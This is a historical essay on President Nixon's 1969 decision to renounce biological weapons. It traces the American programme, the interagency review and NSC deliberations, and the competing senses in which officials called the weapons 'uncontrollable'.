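# Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons and the claim that a weapon is uncontrollable

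## Biological weapons and the American programme before 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whose consequences he described as "potentially uncontrollable". The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the possession of such weapons, but meanwhile secretly built the largest biological weapons programme known. Nothing in the weapon itself can explain why the two rivals made opposite decisions, so the explanation has to come from what each government believed and wanted. On the American side, it starts with the arsenal, the doctrine and the public quarrels that Nixon inherited when he took office in January 1969.

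### The weapon and the terms

A biological weapon consists of a living microorganism meant to cause disease in people, animals or crops, and the means of delivering it. A toxin is a poison made by a living organism. Because it is not itself alive, it falls on the border between biological and chemical weapons.

Planners also sorted agents by their intended effect. Lethal agents were for killing, anticrop agents were for ruining an enemy's harvest, and incapacitants were for making people temporarily ill without killing them. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group to the National Security Council (NSC), where senior foreign and defence officials advise the President, defined incapacitants as agents that cause temporary disability and leave no lasting injury. But President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers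 had warned him in 1966 that some incapacitants would kill a significant number of people if an attacker used massive doses against a large population.

Biological and chemical weapons differ most in their timing. Most chemical agents act quickly, which suits a battlefield, but an army needs large quantities of them. Infections take time to incubate, so the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group saw little use for biological weapons where a commander wants rapid results. But a small quantity can infect people over a very large area. The delay and the wide reach make cities and farmland more natural targets than troops in contact with an enemy.

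Governments that held biological weapons usually justified them by deterrence in kind, meaning that an enemy would fear retaliation with the same type of weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not rule this out, because it forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and some states joined it on conditions. Israel, for example, acceded in February 1969 with the reservation that the Protocol would cease to bind it towards an enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules (Guthrie 2007, *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare*). On such terms, the Protocol amounts to a promise not to use these weapons first, and a state can keep a stockpile for retaliation. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975, so in 1969 it had not accepted even that promise as a treaty obligation.

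### The arsenal

The American programme began in 1942, after the Soviet (1928), British (1934) and Canadian (1940) programmes. Jonathan Tucker recounted this history in "Biological warfare" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's popular book *The Biology of Doom*. The main site was Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, an Army airfield in Frederick, Maryland. In the spring of 1944 Winston Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 biological bombs so that Britain could retaliate if Hitler attacked it with disease. The United States built a large plant in Indiana to meet the request, but the plant was still preparing for production when the war ended. This first big order was meant to deter a German biological attack with the threat of a similar one, though Germany had never produced a practical biological weapon.

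American work on biological weapons continued after the Second World War, which Tucker attributes to bureaucratic momentum and the fear of covert attack. American intelligence officers tracked down Shiro Ishii, the army physician behind Japan's biological warfare unit in occupied Manchuria, and granted him immunity from prosecution in return for the data from his experiments on human beings. Ishii's unit had gone beyond experiments on prisoners, and in 1940 Japanese aircraft had spread plague among Chinese towns and villages. Yet in 1969 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group told the NSC that, as far as anyone knew, no state had used biological agents in modern war. The officials who drafted the report either did not know what their government had obtained from Ishii or did not count it as evidence of such use.

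In 1953 the Army added a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where it later stored the finished weapons. It tested at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and the Central Intelligence Agency acquired a small arsenal for covert operations. By the late 1960s, by Tucker's count, the Army held two lethal microbes, three incapacitating ones and two toxins, one of them lethal. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group counted two incapacitating agents. The United States also had stocks of anticrop agents.

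Tucker calls the American arsenal large and sophisticated and believes that the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, but Nixon's officials described a more modest capability. They listed few means of delivering biological agents, and no missiles in service for the purpose. They put the cost of the whole programme at $36.4 million a year, of which $29.4 million went to research, development and testing, while the proposed chemical warfare budget for the 1970 fiscal year came to $172 million. The Defense Department had cut the research budget since its peak of $39 million in 1964. Living agents decay, so the Army had to replace its stocks every year, and in August 1969 it stopped doing so. The two accounts are compatible if the Army knew a great deal about how to wage biological war but kept only a fairly small force ready to do it.

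### Retaliation, and an unsettled option to strike first

Nobody could say with confidence what the weapons were for. The only public statement of policy by a President came in 1943, when Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not be the first to use poisonous gases and would retaliate in kind if others used them. He did not mention disease, and no American official ever defined which gases he meant.

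Dwight Eisenhower's administration secretly loosened the rule that restricted chemical and biological weapons to retaliation. The basic national security policy he approved in May 1958 provided for their use, on the President's decision, wherever this would make the armed forces more effective. Yet Eisenhower still seems to have understood the policy as one of retaliation only. At an NSC meeting in July 1959 his budget director, Maurice Stans, complained that the government was spending too much on these weapons if it did not mean to use them and too little if it did. Eisenhower replied that the policy he had lived with since 1918 was to have a good defence and then enough weapons to retaliate. A month later the NSC renewed the permissive wording unchanged. In *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, an annotated collection of official documents, Mauroni (2014) notes the contradiction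 between the President's words and his written policy.

The Kennedy administration rescinded that policy in January 1963, and no comprehensive directive took its place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a draft in February 1965 and asked again in May 1966 for a national policy as a matter of priority. In November 1966 McNamara offered the State Department his own draft. According to that draft, the President did not expect to authorise the first use of lethal agents, but might authorise incapacitants "in certain situations of national urgency". McNamara wanted to keep that option open until his staff had better information on how well incapacitants worked and how much political damage their use would do.

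The position was roughly the same three years later. In October 1969 the National Security Council staff wrote that the United States had renounced the first use of lethal biological agents, but that its policy on incapacitants and anticrop agents was "uncertain and undefined", with an option of first use if the President approved. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group could find no presidential directive in force that reserved the decision to him, only a Defense Department rule that did so.

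### What the trials showed

Although the doctrine was unsettled, British and American scientists had gathered a large body of secret field evidence. They had run large trials on land and at sea, exposing thousands of animals to clouds of microbes, and in a few cases had tested nonlethal agents on human volunteers. Tucker gives the most detail on a 1964 series over the Pacific, which used live organisms and caged monkeys. The largest cloud remained infectious over many miles of open water. He concludes from this series that attacks on the populations of entire cities were feasible. He also holds that the trials as a whole had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions.

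Other tests simulated attacks to probe American defences. Staff from Fort Detrick carried out a mock covert attack on a federal office building in Washington without telling its workers or managers, and nobody challenged them. Guthrie lists their account under June 1969, and Senator Gary Hart quoted from it in 1975 at the hearings of the Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies. Such results gave the government good reason to believe that biological weapons could harm cities. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that the country had no system for detecting a biological attack and no effective medical protection against a large one, and that no other nation was known to have solved these problems.

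This evidence is hard to reconcile with the later official line that the weapon was too unreliable to be worth having. The disagreement was already visible in December 1966, when the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a body of outside scientists, advised Johnson that the risk from massive use of biological weapons was "essentially impossible to predict". An attack might leave behind a lasting centre of infection. Nobody had much experience of how releasing large numbers of infectious organisms affects a region's natural balance. Large-scale use might also, at least in theory, produce new and more virulent strains. The committee added that it had neither seen nor been able to think of a scenario in which the military value looked significant.

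Mauroni, who directed the Air Force's centre for the study of unconventional weapons and has little patience with disarmers, doubts that the committee seriously evaluated the existing weapons. He argues that the questions about effectiveness "were easily answerable" because the military was testing delivery systems and demonstrating that they covered large areas. On the risk of epidemics, Tucker, who has more sympathy for the ban, points out that none of the agents in the American arsenal passed from person to person.

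Both objections weaken part of what the scientists wrote. The trials undercut any suggestion that the weapon would fail, and they make the committee's doubts about military effect look under-researched. They are much weaker evidence about what would follow an attack. A trial over open ocean in a steady breeze can measure where a cloud goes and how long it stays dangerous, but not whether a disease would become established among animals in a region it had never reached before, which can happen even with a microbe that does not pass between people. Even on the cloud's path, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group conceded in 1969 that there was considerable uncertainty about the effect of different terrain and weather on particular agents. "Predictable" and "unpredictable" largely described different things, but officials would go on using the two words as if they contradicted each other.

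### How the subject became a political problem

PSAC had wanted Johnson to say publicly that the United States would not be the first to use biological weapons. McNamara and the Acting Secretary of State, Nicholas Katzenbach, agreed with the wording, but the Joint Chiefs objected and McNamara did not press the point. In February 1967 a delegation brought the White House a petition from more than 5,000 scientists and physicians, 127 of them members of the National Academy of Sciences. The signers asked for a review of policy, a declaration of no first use, and an end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam. The White House drafted a statement in March. The Joint Chiefs objected again, arguing that a President should not publicly give up options he might want later, and in May McNamara advised against issuing it. Johnson had the question before him for months and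 did not act on it.

Vietnam was the main reason the question kept coming up. American forces had sprayed herbicides there since 1962 and used tear gas since 1965. McNamara had defended tear gas to Johnson as a way to clear tunnels and shelters with fewer deaths, especially among civilians, and had predicted that critics would call it poison gas. By 1969 the Army was buying four million pounds of tear gas a year, and the National Security Council staff acknowledged that commanders were using it alongside high explosives and other lethal weapons, well beyond the humanitarian purposes the government had first announced. Washington held that the Geneva Protocol covered neither tear gas nor herbicides, but many governments disagreed.

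In March 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway, Utah, went wrong, and 3,000 sheep (a figure Tucker takes from Regis) died on grazing land to the north. On 4 February 1969 NBC broadcast a television programme about chemical weapons. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from Buffalo, saw it and began to ask questions in public. He later remarked on how little Congress had known. In April the *New York Times* took up his questions on its editorial page. It complained that since 1964 outsiders had been unable to work out what the government was spending on these weapons, and asked whether the government really planned to answer a germ attack in kind.

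A third quarrel was over the disposal of old chemical munitions, which the Army had been sinking at sea. In the spring of 1969 it planned to send another 27,000 tons of poison gas to the East Coast to be sunk. On 12 May it postponed the shipment so that the National Academy of Sciences could examine the plan. In June the Academy's panel recommended that the Army destroy obsolete gas where it was stored, if possible, and the Defense Department accepted the advice.

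Constituents could now picture the hazard, and Congress responded through the budget. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, traces how hearings in the spring of 1969 led the Senate Armed Services Committee to vote to strike the entire $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research. In August, amendments to the defence procurement bill restricted open-air tests of lethal agents and required the Defense Secretary to report to Congress twice a year on what he spent.

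Hardly any of this concerned biological weapons. Nerve gas killed the sheep, and the cargo the Army meant to dump at sea was chemical, as were the tear gas and herbicides. Biological weapons came under attack largely because officials, journalists and scientists treated chemical and biological warfare as one subject, "CBW", and because both were covered by secrecy. Nixon's Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, saw the problem and told his staff in the summer of 1969 to stop using the term, according to the meeting summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. On 30 April he had already written to Henry Kissinger, the President's national security adviser, that the administration would come "under increasing fire" and that the NSC should take up the whole matter soon. Four weeks later Kissinger ordered the review that led to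 Nixon's decision.

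## How the 1969 review judged biological weapons

Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May 1969 in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), which Guthrie reprints. Nixon wanted a single study of chemical and biological agents, covering the threat, the circumstances in which the weapons might be useful, the concepts for using, testing and storing them, the aims of research, the line between lethal and non-lethal agents, and arms control. He also asked about allies, law, cost and public relations. He did not ask whether the user of a biological weapon could control its effects. Most of the officials who took up that question over the next six months treated it as part of whether the weapons were useful.

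The study went to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, under Ronald Spiers of the State Department, with a deadline of 5 September. Kissinger addressed the order to the Secretaries of State and Defense, the Director of Central Intelligence, the President's science adviser and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, received a copy. The study became public on 18 June, when the *New York Times* reported that Nixon had ordered it.

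### The scientists and the Pentagon

The PSAC panel that reported to the review thought poorly of biological weapons. It found that the agents act slowly, have effects that are hard to predict, and do not keep long in storage. A commander could do little with them on a battlefield, and a President who had nuclear weapons did not need them to destroy cities. The panel also repeated the committee's 1966 warnings about mutation and lasting infection, this time in wildlife.

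Most of these objections are about military usefulness. A weapon that spoils in storage and takes days to work is a poor one, whatever one thinks of its morality. Only the worries about wildlife and mutation concern people who have no part in the war.

The first Pentagon paper on military options contradicted the scientists by describing biological weapons as reliable and controllable. There were some grounds for this, since the secret trials of the 1960s had gone much as planned. Laird withdrew the paper. He had been watching the drafting closely. In an instruction since published by the State Department, he told Warren Nutter, the assistant secretary in charge, that the department's contribution should reflect all the interested offices and that he wanted to be consulted as the papers took shape. He added by hand, "As you know I requested this study". In November he told Kissinger that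 nobody could support biological warfare, and a paper that praised the weapon would have committed his department to supporting it.

The Defense Department's contribution was late. Spiers and Morton Halperin of the NSC staff both warned Kissinger about the delay in September, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. By the end of that month, as the decisive weeks began, Laird's civilian staff favoured research for defence only, but the Joint Chiefs did not. On 17 October, according to an editorial note in the documents that Mauroni reprints, Wheeler sent Laird the policy the Chiefs recommended. They opposed any declaration against first use and wanted vigorous research to maintain both offensive and defensive capabilities.

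In a statement to the press that summer, Laird had already given a reason to consider biological weapons a weak deterrent, unrelated to whether they could be controlled. He argued that a country attacked with disease could not always determine who had done it. A threat to reply in kind does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. He also defended continued research as a source of vaccines and treatments and as insurance against technological surprise.

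### Meselson's argument against pioneering a cheap weapon

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, worked on the question from outside the government and had helped gather signatures for the scientists' petition of 1967. On 30 April 1969, the day Laird asked Kissinger for a review, Meselson testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about chemical and biological weapons. Kissinger had been his colleague at Harvard. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) describes the two meeting by chance at an airport after Nixon had asked Kissinger to look into the matter. The piece is a tribute to Nixon and gets at least one thing wrong, since the government did not stop all research, so the anecdote deserves some caution.

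In September 1969 Meselson privately circulated a 13-page paper, "The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925", which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists among the key documents. Others also wrote to Kissinger, including in a letter of 25 August (Meselson CBW Archive, 1969) about a meeting whose participants wanted a comprehensive study and debate before the administration took any public position.

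Meselson has since explained that his case for giving up biological weapons assumed they could be made to work. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford. A biological weapon might one day kill on a comparable scale for far less money, which would make it worth more to a poor state than to a rich one. If the Americans kept perfecting it, they would pay for the pioneering work and others would copy the result. On this argument, the low price that advocates counted in the weapon's favour was the best reason to give it up.

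The officials in the review accepted most of Meselson's premises. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wrote that a state with even a limited industrial base could acquire a crude capability, that much of the technology was openly available and that the cost need not be high. When Kissinger asked whether countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone in the room agreed that they could. But the Group did not draw Meselson's conclusion or include it among the reasons it listed against keeping a lethal capability. It came closest when discussing the British draft treaty, where it noted that if the United States gave the weapon up, it would want others to promise the same.

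Meselson's argument is open to the objection that, if the technology was already in the open literature, American restraint could not keep it from anyone who wanted it. But the literature could not supply proof that such weapons worked over large areas, which the Americans had obtained in expensive secret trials. Restraint would also avoid giving other governments the example of the strongest military power treating disease as a normal part of its arsenal. His argument is therefore strongest as a reason against further development and against advertising the results. It gives much less assurance about a rival that could afford its own trials.

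### The Review Group on 30 October

Kissinger chaired the Review Group, which prepared questions for the NSC and met on 30 October. In notes for the meeting, which appear in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, his staff told him that the "effectiveness and controllability" of both lethal and incapacitating agents were "admittedly questionable". They expected general agreement on research for defence only, with a possible dissent from the Joint Chiefs. The staff were not yet thinking of an irreversible step, since they noted that the country could quickly go back to making agents for attack if it kept a research base and held the existing plant in readiness.

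Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs, dissented and wanted to keep the full capability. As Kissinger understood the case against him, retaliating with disease would be ineffective because it would take time to detect the attack, deliver a reply and wait for it to take effect. Kissinger's summary added that nuclear and other weapons made such retaliation unnecessary. Vincent McRae, from the office of the President's science adviser, said the military would rarely choose biological weapons because of the incubation period and the uncertain human response.

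Yet the same people thought biological weapons could be very deadly. Vannoy said they would be highly effective against a civilian population, and Kissinger thought their main use would be against population centres over a period of time. Henry Loomis of the United States Information Agency mentioned American experiments indicating that they would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. Nobody at the meeting claimed that they would fail to kill people in cities, so the objection that they were ineffective concerned battlefields and timely retaliation.

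Spiers could imagine the United States using biological weapons first, almost as a strategic weapon, but he thought it would also use nuclear weapons in such a war. Kissinger asked why it would then need biological ones. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction one wanted, and gave the example of Western Europe, presumably meaning allied territory that the enemy had overrun. Kissinger asked whether they could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared.

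The admiral's answer was odd, because he had a better one available. As Tucker noted, the American agents were not contagious, so an attack with the existing stocks would not have set off the kind of epidemic that Kissinger described. According to the minutes, nobody made that point. Later in the meeting, McRae said that an effective chemical incapacitant would be more useful because it would act quickly and predictably and would not be contagious, as if biological weapons in general were contagious. Part of the officials' concern was thus about biological weapons in general more than the existing American stocks. That was still a reasonable concern when deciding whether to keep developing new ones.

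As a possible use of incapacitants, Vannoy described making an island's defenders ill for a week or so before a landing. Kissinger asked whether the illness might kill people who were already weak. Vannoy acknowledged that some people would die, possibly children, the elderly and people with other illnesses. McRae doubted that anyone had enough data to assess the weapon even on an island. Spiers thought there was a consensus to keep only research, with offensive work limited to what defence required.

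Vannoy also argued that if the superpowers signed a strict nuclear arms control agreement, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it. The strength of this argument depended on what the Soviet Union had, and the people at the meeting knew very little about that. Edward Proctor of the Central Intelligence Agency had information on Soviet and Warsaw Pact chemical exercises but none on biological ones. Loomis remarked that the best use of biological weapons would be clandestine, which would hardly require field exercises. Kissinger recalled a Czech chemist who had told him about a major effort under way, but he was not sure whether it was chemical or biological.

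For the same meeting, the National Security Council staff had written that no nation was known to regard biological weapons as even an important part of its security. Intelligence was so thin that this mostly reflected how little the United States knew. The staff also doubted that better intelligence would change the policy. They accepted that a covert attack might kill a large part of the American population, but thought the government would probably detect neither the attack nor the attacker. They therefore saw little to be done beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices.

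The group sent the paper back with seven changes, set out in minutes scanned by the Nixon Library (2019). The most consequential was to sort eleven mixed issues into biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol as it applied to tear gas and herbicides. The President could then decide about biological weapons separately from chemical weapons.

### The case for and against on paper

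The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group finished its revised report on 10 November. The group gave three arguments for keeping a lethal biological capability. The first was that having the weapon could help deter others from using it. The second was that without the means of production and delivery, the country could not rebuild the capability in the warning time it was likely to get. The third was that keeping it preserved an option, either as a strategic weapon or as a hedge against technological surprise, at very little additional cost.

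The Group gave three arguments against keeping a lethal biological capability. Control of the area of effect of known agents was "uncertain", the United States did not appear to need such a capability to deter a strategic biological attack, and keeping one would limit the country's flexibility in supporting arms control.

In a footnote to the word "uncertain", the Group stated that biological agents require large safety zones but that control was possible in anything other than a strategic attack, "based on results of testing to date". This was a much reduced version of the withdrawn Pentagon paper's view, though the wording may not have come from there. The exception for strategic attacks mattered because the NSC staff had described lethal biological agents as "generally strategic, purely anti-population weapons". The tests suggested that a commander could control the effects on a battlefield,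 but he would seldom want a weapon there that took days to work. The Group did not claim that anyone could control disease in an attack on cities, where it might do what its advocates hoped.

The arguments for and against incapacitants were more evenly balanced. These weapons might help prepare a landing, disrupt the enemy's rear or neutralise pockets of troops, and could sometimes be more humane than conventional weapons. But their value as a deterrent was doubtful, and most nations would regard their first use as illegal. An enemy under attack also might not distinguish between a disease meant to disable and one meant to kill. This last objection concerns control over the enemy's response rather than over the disease itself.

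The Group also had to describe what would remain of the programme if the United States gave up the weapon. It offered research for both offence and defence, or research for defence alone, and admitted that the line between them was blurred because defensive work needs some offensive work. Research for defence alone would be cheaper, and no one could interpret it as preparation for war, but it would produce less knowledge and increase the risk of technological surprise. The Joint Chiefs pressed this objection hardest, arguing that nobody can design a defence without knowing what the attack would be like.

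On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon a summary and recommendations. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported limiting research to defence, and Kissinger recommended this too, with just enough offensive work to guard against surprise. He gave Nixon four reasons from supporters of this option, only one of which involved control. Nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic biological attack. The control and effectiveness of biological weapons were uncertain, as was the value of incapacitants for deterrence or retaliation. Using biological weapons first could lead to escalation, and most nations would consider it illegal. Research would protect the country against surprise.

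### The National Security Council meeting of 18 November

Laird telephoned Kissinger the evening before the meeting and again the next morning. He complained that the paper had overlooked public affairs. People could support biological research, he said, but "biological warfare cannot be supported by anyone". He also did not think that biological warfare was a strategic weapon. The NSC staff thought its use was almost entirely strategic, but both had reached the same recommendation.

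Nixon opened the NSC meeting by calling its topic "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed him on the Soviet Union. Helms's prepared text, quoted in the notes to the minutes, began with the admission that very little was known about Soviet capabilities and intentions in this field.

Wheeler spoke next, mostly about chemical weapons, which he defended as a deterrent. He said the biological programme was also valuable mainly as a deterrent, and that if deterrence failed, it offered a modest ability to retaliate, with stocks measured in pounds, not tons. Without biological weapons, the United States would have to answer an enemy's use of disease with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, and a nuclear answer risked escalation. Agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. The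 plant at Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but once closed it would take two or three years to reactivate. The Chiefs thought being unable to respond would be a catastrophe, and nobody could easily verify what the enemy had, so they wanted to keep the stockpile and the option to produce more.

Lee DuBridge, the President's science adviser, argued that biological weapons did not have great military value for retaliation. Incubation might take two weeks, he said, and then it might take two more to retaliate. He was also unsure about possible epidemics, saying, "We don't know how it spreads."

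Wheeler had a serious argument, and Mauroni still makes it. Mauroni's commentary calls the claim that nuclear weapons make biological ones superfluous popular but insufficient, because a country that cannot reply in kind might have to choose between escalating to nuclear war and doing too little. The argument for replying in kind is stronger for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Nerve gas acts quickly enough for such a reply to affect the battle in which the enemy used it. On DuBridge's timetable, a biological reply would take effect about a month after the attack, long after the President would have had to choose some other response. By Wheeler's own figures, the biological stock was measured in pounds and had no missiles to carry it, which made it an unconvincing alternative to nuclear retaliation.

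Nixon then asked whether the British draft treaty would allow research for defence. William Rogers, the Secretary of State, thought the language was flexible enough. Wheeler, who had predicted a catastrophe a few minutes earlier, then accepted the position of every other agency. He said the Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological warfare as about chemical warfare, and would like to see a minimal defensive research programme.

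The minutes record no reason for the change, but Laird's remarks suggest one. He repeated his complaint from the summer about lumping the two kinds of weapon together. He said it turned people who opposed biological warfare against chemical warfare too, and that the country needed chemical weapons for deterrence, while biological weapons had no deterrent value. He wanted to renounce biological warfare but continue immunisation and research. This would have appealed to a general who cared mainly about the chemical arsenal, because giving up a small programme with little support would make a larger one easier to defend in Congress.

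Nixon seems to have needed little persuading. He suggested moving some of the programmes to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where the government could still get the information it needed and the scientists would feel more comfortable. Rogers observed that there was little disagreement. Kissinger advised the President to reflect for a day before issuing a formal decision.

### Three claims inside "uncontrollable"

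During the 1969 review, participants made three separate charges against biological weapons, and "uncontrollable" can refer to any of them. The first is that the weapons are unreliable, so a commander cannot count on them to do what he wants. The second is that they endanger their user, because the disease may reach his own troops, his allies or ground he means to occupy. The third is that they endanger everyone, including people far from the war and people who live after it.

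The PSAC panel and McRae both criticized biological weapons as unreliable, with the panel citing slow action and short storage life. The NSC staff stated the charge most precisely. In their summary for the October meeting, they called biological agents "relatively unreliable", meaning that the effects are difficult to predict, and separately "relatively uncontrollable", meaning that nobody can confidently confine the effects, even within a large target area. A weapon can have one fault without the other. It might infect exactly as many people as planned and then spread further, or it might stay within its target and infect hardly anyone.

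The staff's definition of "uncontrollable" implies that biological weapons could endanger the side using them, as do the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's doubts about the area of effect and its remark about safety zones. Kissinger raised this danger most concretely when he asked about Eastern Europe. None of them spelled out the danger to American troops, and they treated it as a limit on when the weapon would be useful. Engineering might ease such a limit, as the footnote about testing implied, and a military planner could hope to do so with better trials or a better choice of agent.

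The danger to everyone appears in far fewer places. The PSAC panel raised it by citing possible mutation and new infections in wildlife, and DuBridge touched on it when he spoke of epidemics. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group observed that some agents could spread disease beyond the people first infected, but it did not include lasting infection or mutation among its reasons against the weapon. Neither did Kissinger in his memorandum to Nixon. This was the only objection that would apply equally to every government, and it had almost disappeared by the time the argument reached the President.

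The 1969 review judged biological weapons mainly on their usefulness. The NSC staff wrote that lethal biological agents had no clearly defined military utility because they were unreliable and uncontrollable, would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and could retaliate only after a delay. Lack of control was therefore one of several reasons for concluding that the weapon was not worth having. Even if someone had shown in November 1969 that the user could confine the effects perfectly, the redundancy and delays would have remained, along with the political disadvantages of keeping the weapon.

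The treatment of chemical weapons also suggests that deterrence mattered more than controllability. At the NSC meeting, Wheeler, Laird and DuBridge all wanted to keep a chemical arsenal and cited deterrence. None of them argued that gas was acceptable because a commander could confine it. The officials also went on relying on nuclear weapons, whose effects are hard to contain. They accepted weapons of wide and uncertain effect if they believed the weapons deterred an enemy, and gave up biological weapons, which they thought did not.

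The minutes are condensed, so doubts about control may have mattered more to some participants than the record shows. For DuBridge in particular, not knowing how disease would spread was in itself a reason to renounce the weapons. This uncertainty also weakened the case for deterrence, because a threat to use a weapon that might spread unpredictably is not very credible, and that made the decision easier to accept.

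Meselson's argument conflicts with the others. An official who believed that biological weapons were useless could give them up without much concern about what a rival did. Meselson expected the weapons to become cheap and effective, so anyone who believed him had to take a rival's programme very seriously. Both beliefs supported renunciation in 1969, so the reviewers did not have to choose between them, but Meselson's implied that the United States would need to know more about Soviet laboratories afterwards. At the end of the discussion Nixon asked for a simple statement within 48 hours, to be followed by a positive public one.

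## Nixon's announcement and the decision on toxins

On the morning of 25 November 1969, a week after the NSC meeting, Nixon briefed congressional leaders, then announced his decisions in the Roosevelt Room of the White House and issued a written statement. The same day, Kissinger sent the departments a top-secret memorandum ordering them to carry out the policy. All three texts renounced every kind of biological warfare, including the use of incapacitants. The memorandum left out the reason Nixon gave in both public texts, but it was the only one to explain how much research would continue.

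### The public reason and the secret order

In the written version, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. He had "therefore" decided to give them up, confine research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and ask the Defense Department how to dispose of the stocks.

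In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) gave almost the same reason aloud. He added that the subject had been "considered taboo" during his eight years on Eisenhower's National Security Council. That was an exaggeration, since Eisenhower and his budget director had argued about these weapons there in July 1959. Nixon also said that people are usually more frightened by what they do not know than by what they do, and that he had based his policy on facts and not on fears, which was an odd introduction to a decision he justified by the weapon's unpredictability.

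Nixon's written statement addressed the possibility that another government might cheat, but his spoken remarks in the Roosevelt Room did not. In the statement he promised that the new policy would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who did not observe "these rational restraints", because the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. In the spoken remarks he mentioned instead a useful by-product, new knowledge about immunisation against any disease that might spread.

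The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, contained Kissinger's orders. It gave no reasons for them and did not mention epidemics or future generations. It confined the programme to research and development for defensive purposes, as Nixon had said in public, but added a qualification he had not mentioned, that the limit did not rule out research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that officials needed to understand to decide on defences.

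This sentence met the Joint Chiefs' main objection to purely defensive research. A government can fairly call such work defensive, as Nixon did in public, but the public could not have guessed from his description that it would include studying how to attack. The order also set no limit on the scale of this research and did not specify who would judge whether a particular project was necessary. It only required a committee of senior officials to review the programme every year.

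Officials had mostly judged biological weapons by their usefulness, whereas Nixon publicly described them as a danger to mankind. His scientific advisers had warned of this danger, and he hedged the claim with "may" and "potentially". But he chose the objection that had counted for least in the papers that reached him, and it applied poorly to the American stocks, which were not contagious.

Nixon left the military argument out of his own texts, but his administration did not entirely hide it. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes the notes that Kissinger's staff prepared for his briefings of congressional leaders and the press. The arguments for and against in those notes mirrored those in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's report. Leaving the military argument out made political sense, because a President who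 called the weapon inefficient would invite the question of what he would do if somebody improved it. Calling it a danger to everyone also gave other governments a reason to follow him.

### Why Nixon gave them up

Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. Historians, including Tucker and Erin Mahan, have therefore had to reconstruct the motives and have found several.

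Nuclear weapons gave Nixon a substitute for biological ones, as Kissinger had told him on 17 November. But this does not explain why he acted in 1969, since the United States had possessed nuclear weapons for almost the whole life of the biological programme, or why he kept chemical weapons. The decision assumed that nuclear weapons would deter a chemical and biological attack, but officials had not fully worked this out. In February 1971, fifteen months after the renunciation, Nixon received the NSC Under Secretaries Committee's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) with a covering memorandum that asked for a study of what would adequately deter such an attack.

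Few people in the Pentagon were willing to defend the weapon. Time's *Banning the Germs* reported the announcement as a rebuff to the generals, but Wheeler had already given way at the NSC meeting. The civilians had moved even earlier. In Wampler's summary, Spiers advised Rogers to support the position of the Secretary of Defense, so the State Department was backing a policy that Laird already favoured. This lack of resistance is the clearest difference from the Johnson administration, in which the Joint Chiefs blocked a much weaker declaration. It helps explain why Nixon could give up the weapon when Johnson had not, though not why he wanted to.

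Laird's wish to protect the chemical arsenal is the best documented of the motives. The first decision in NSDM 35 was to replace the term "CBW" with separate references to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. In a memorandum on terminology of 9 December, which Wampler summarises, Laird argued that the two programmes differed in strategic concept, deterrent value and the tactics of retaliation, and that separating them might bring "potential humanitarian dividends". The Council's staff agreed in January. The United States kept its chemical weapons, including most of those overseas, for deterrence and retaliation. The chemical programme lasted another two decades, until President George H. W. Bush cancelled it in expectation of a treaty. There is much less evidence that Nixon shared Laird's motive, although he accepted the policy that came from it.

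He certainly wanted the credit. Wampler cites the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, for 25 November. Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this, or other arms control successes, because he lacked the confidence of the public and of foreign leaders. Haldeman noted that Nixon thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about". A diary entry by a close aide is good evidence of what Nixon wanted people to think of the decision. It is weaker evidence that he made the decision for that reason. (Wampler places the announcement at Fort Detrick, but the official text of the remarks places it at the White House.)

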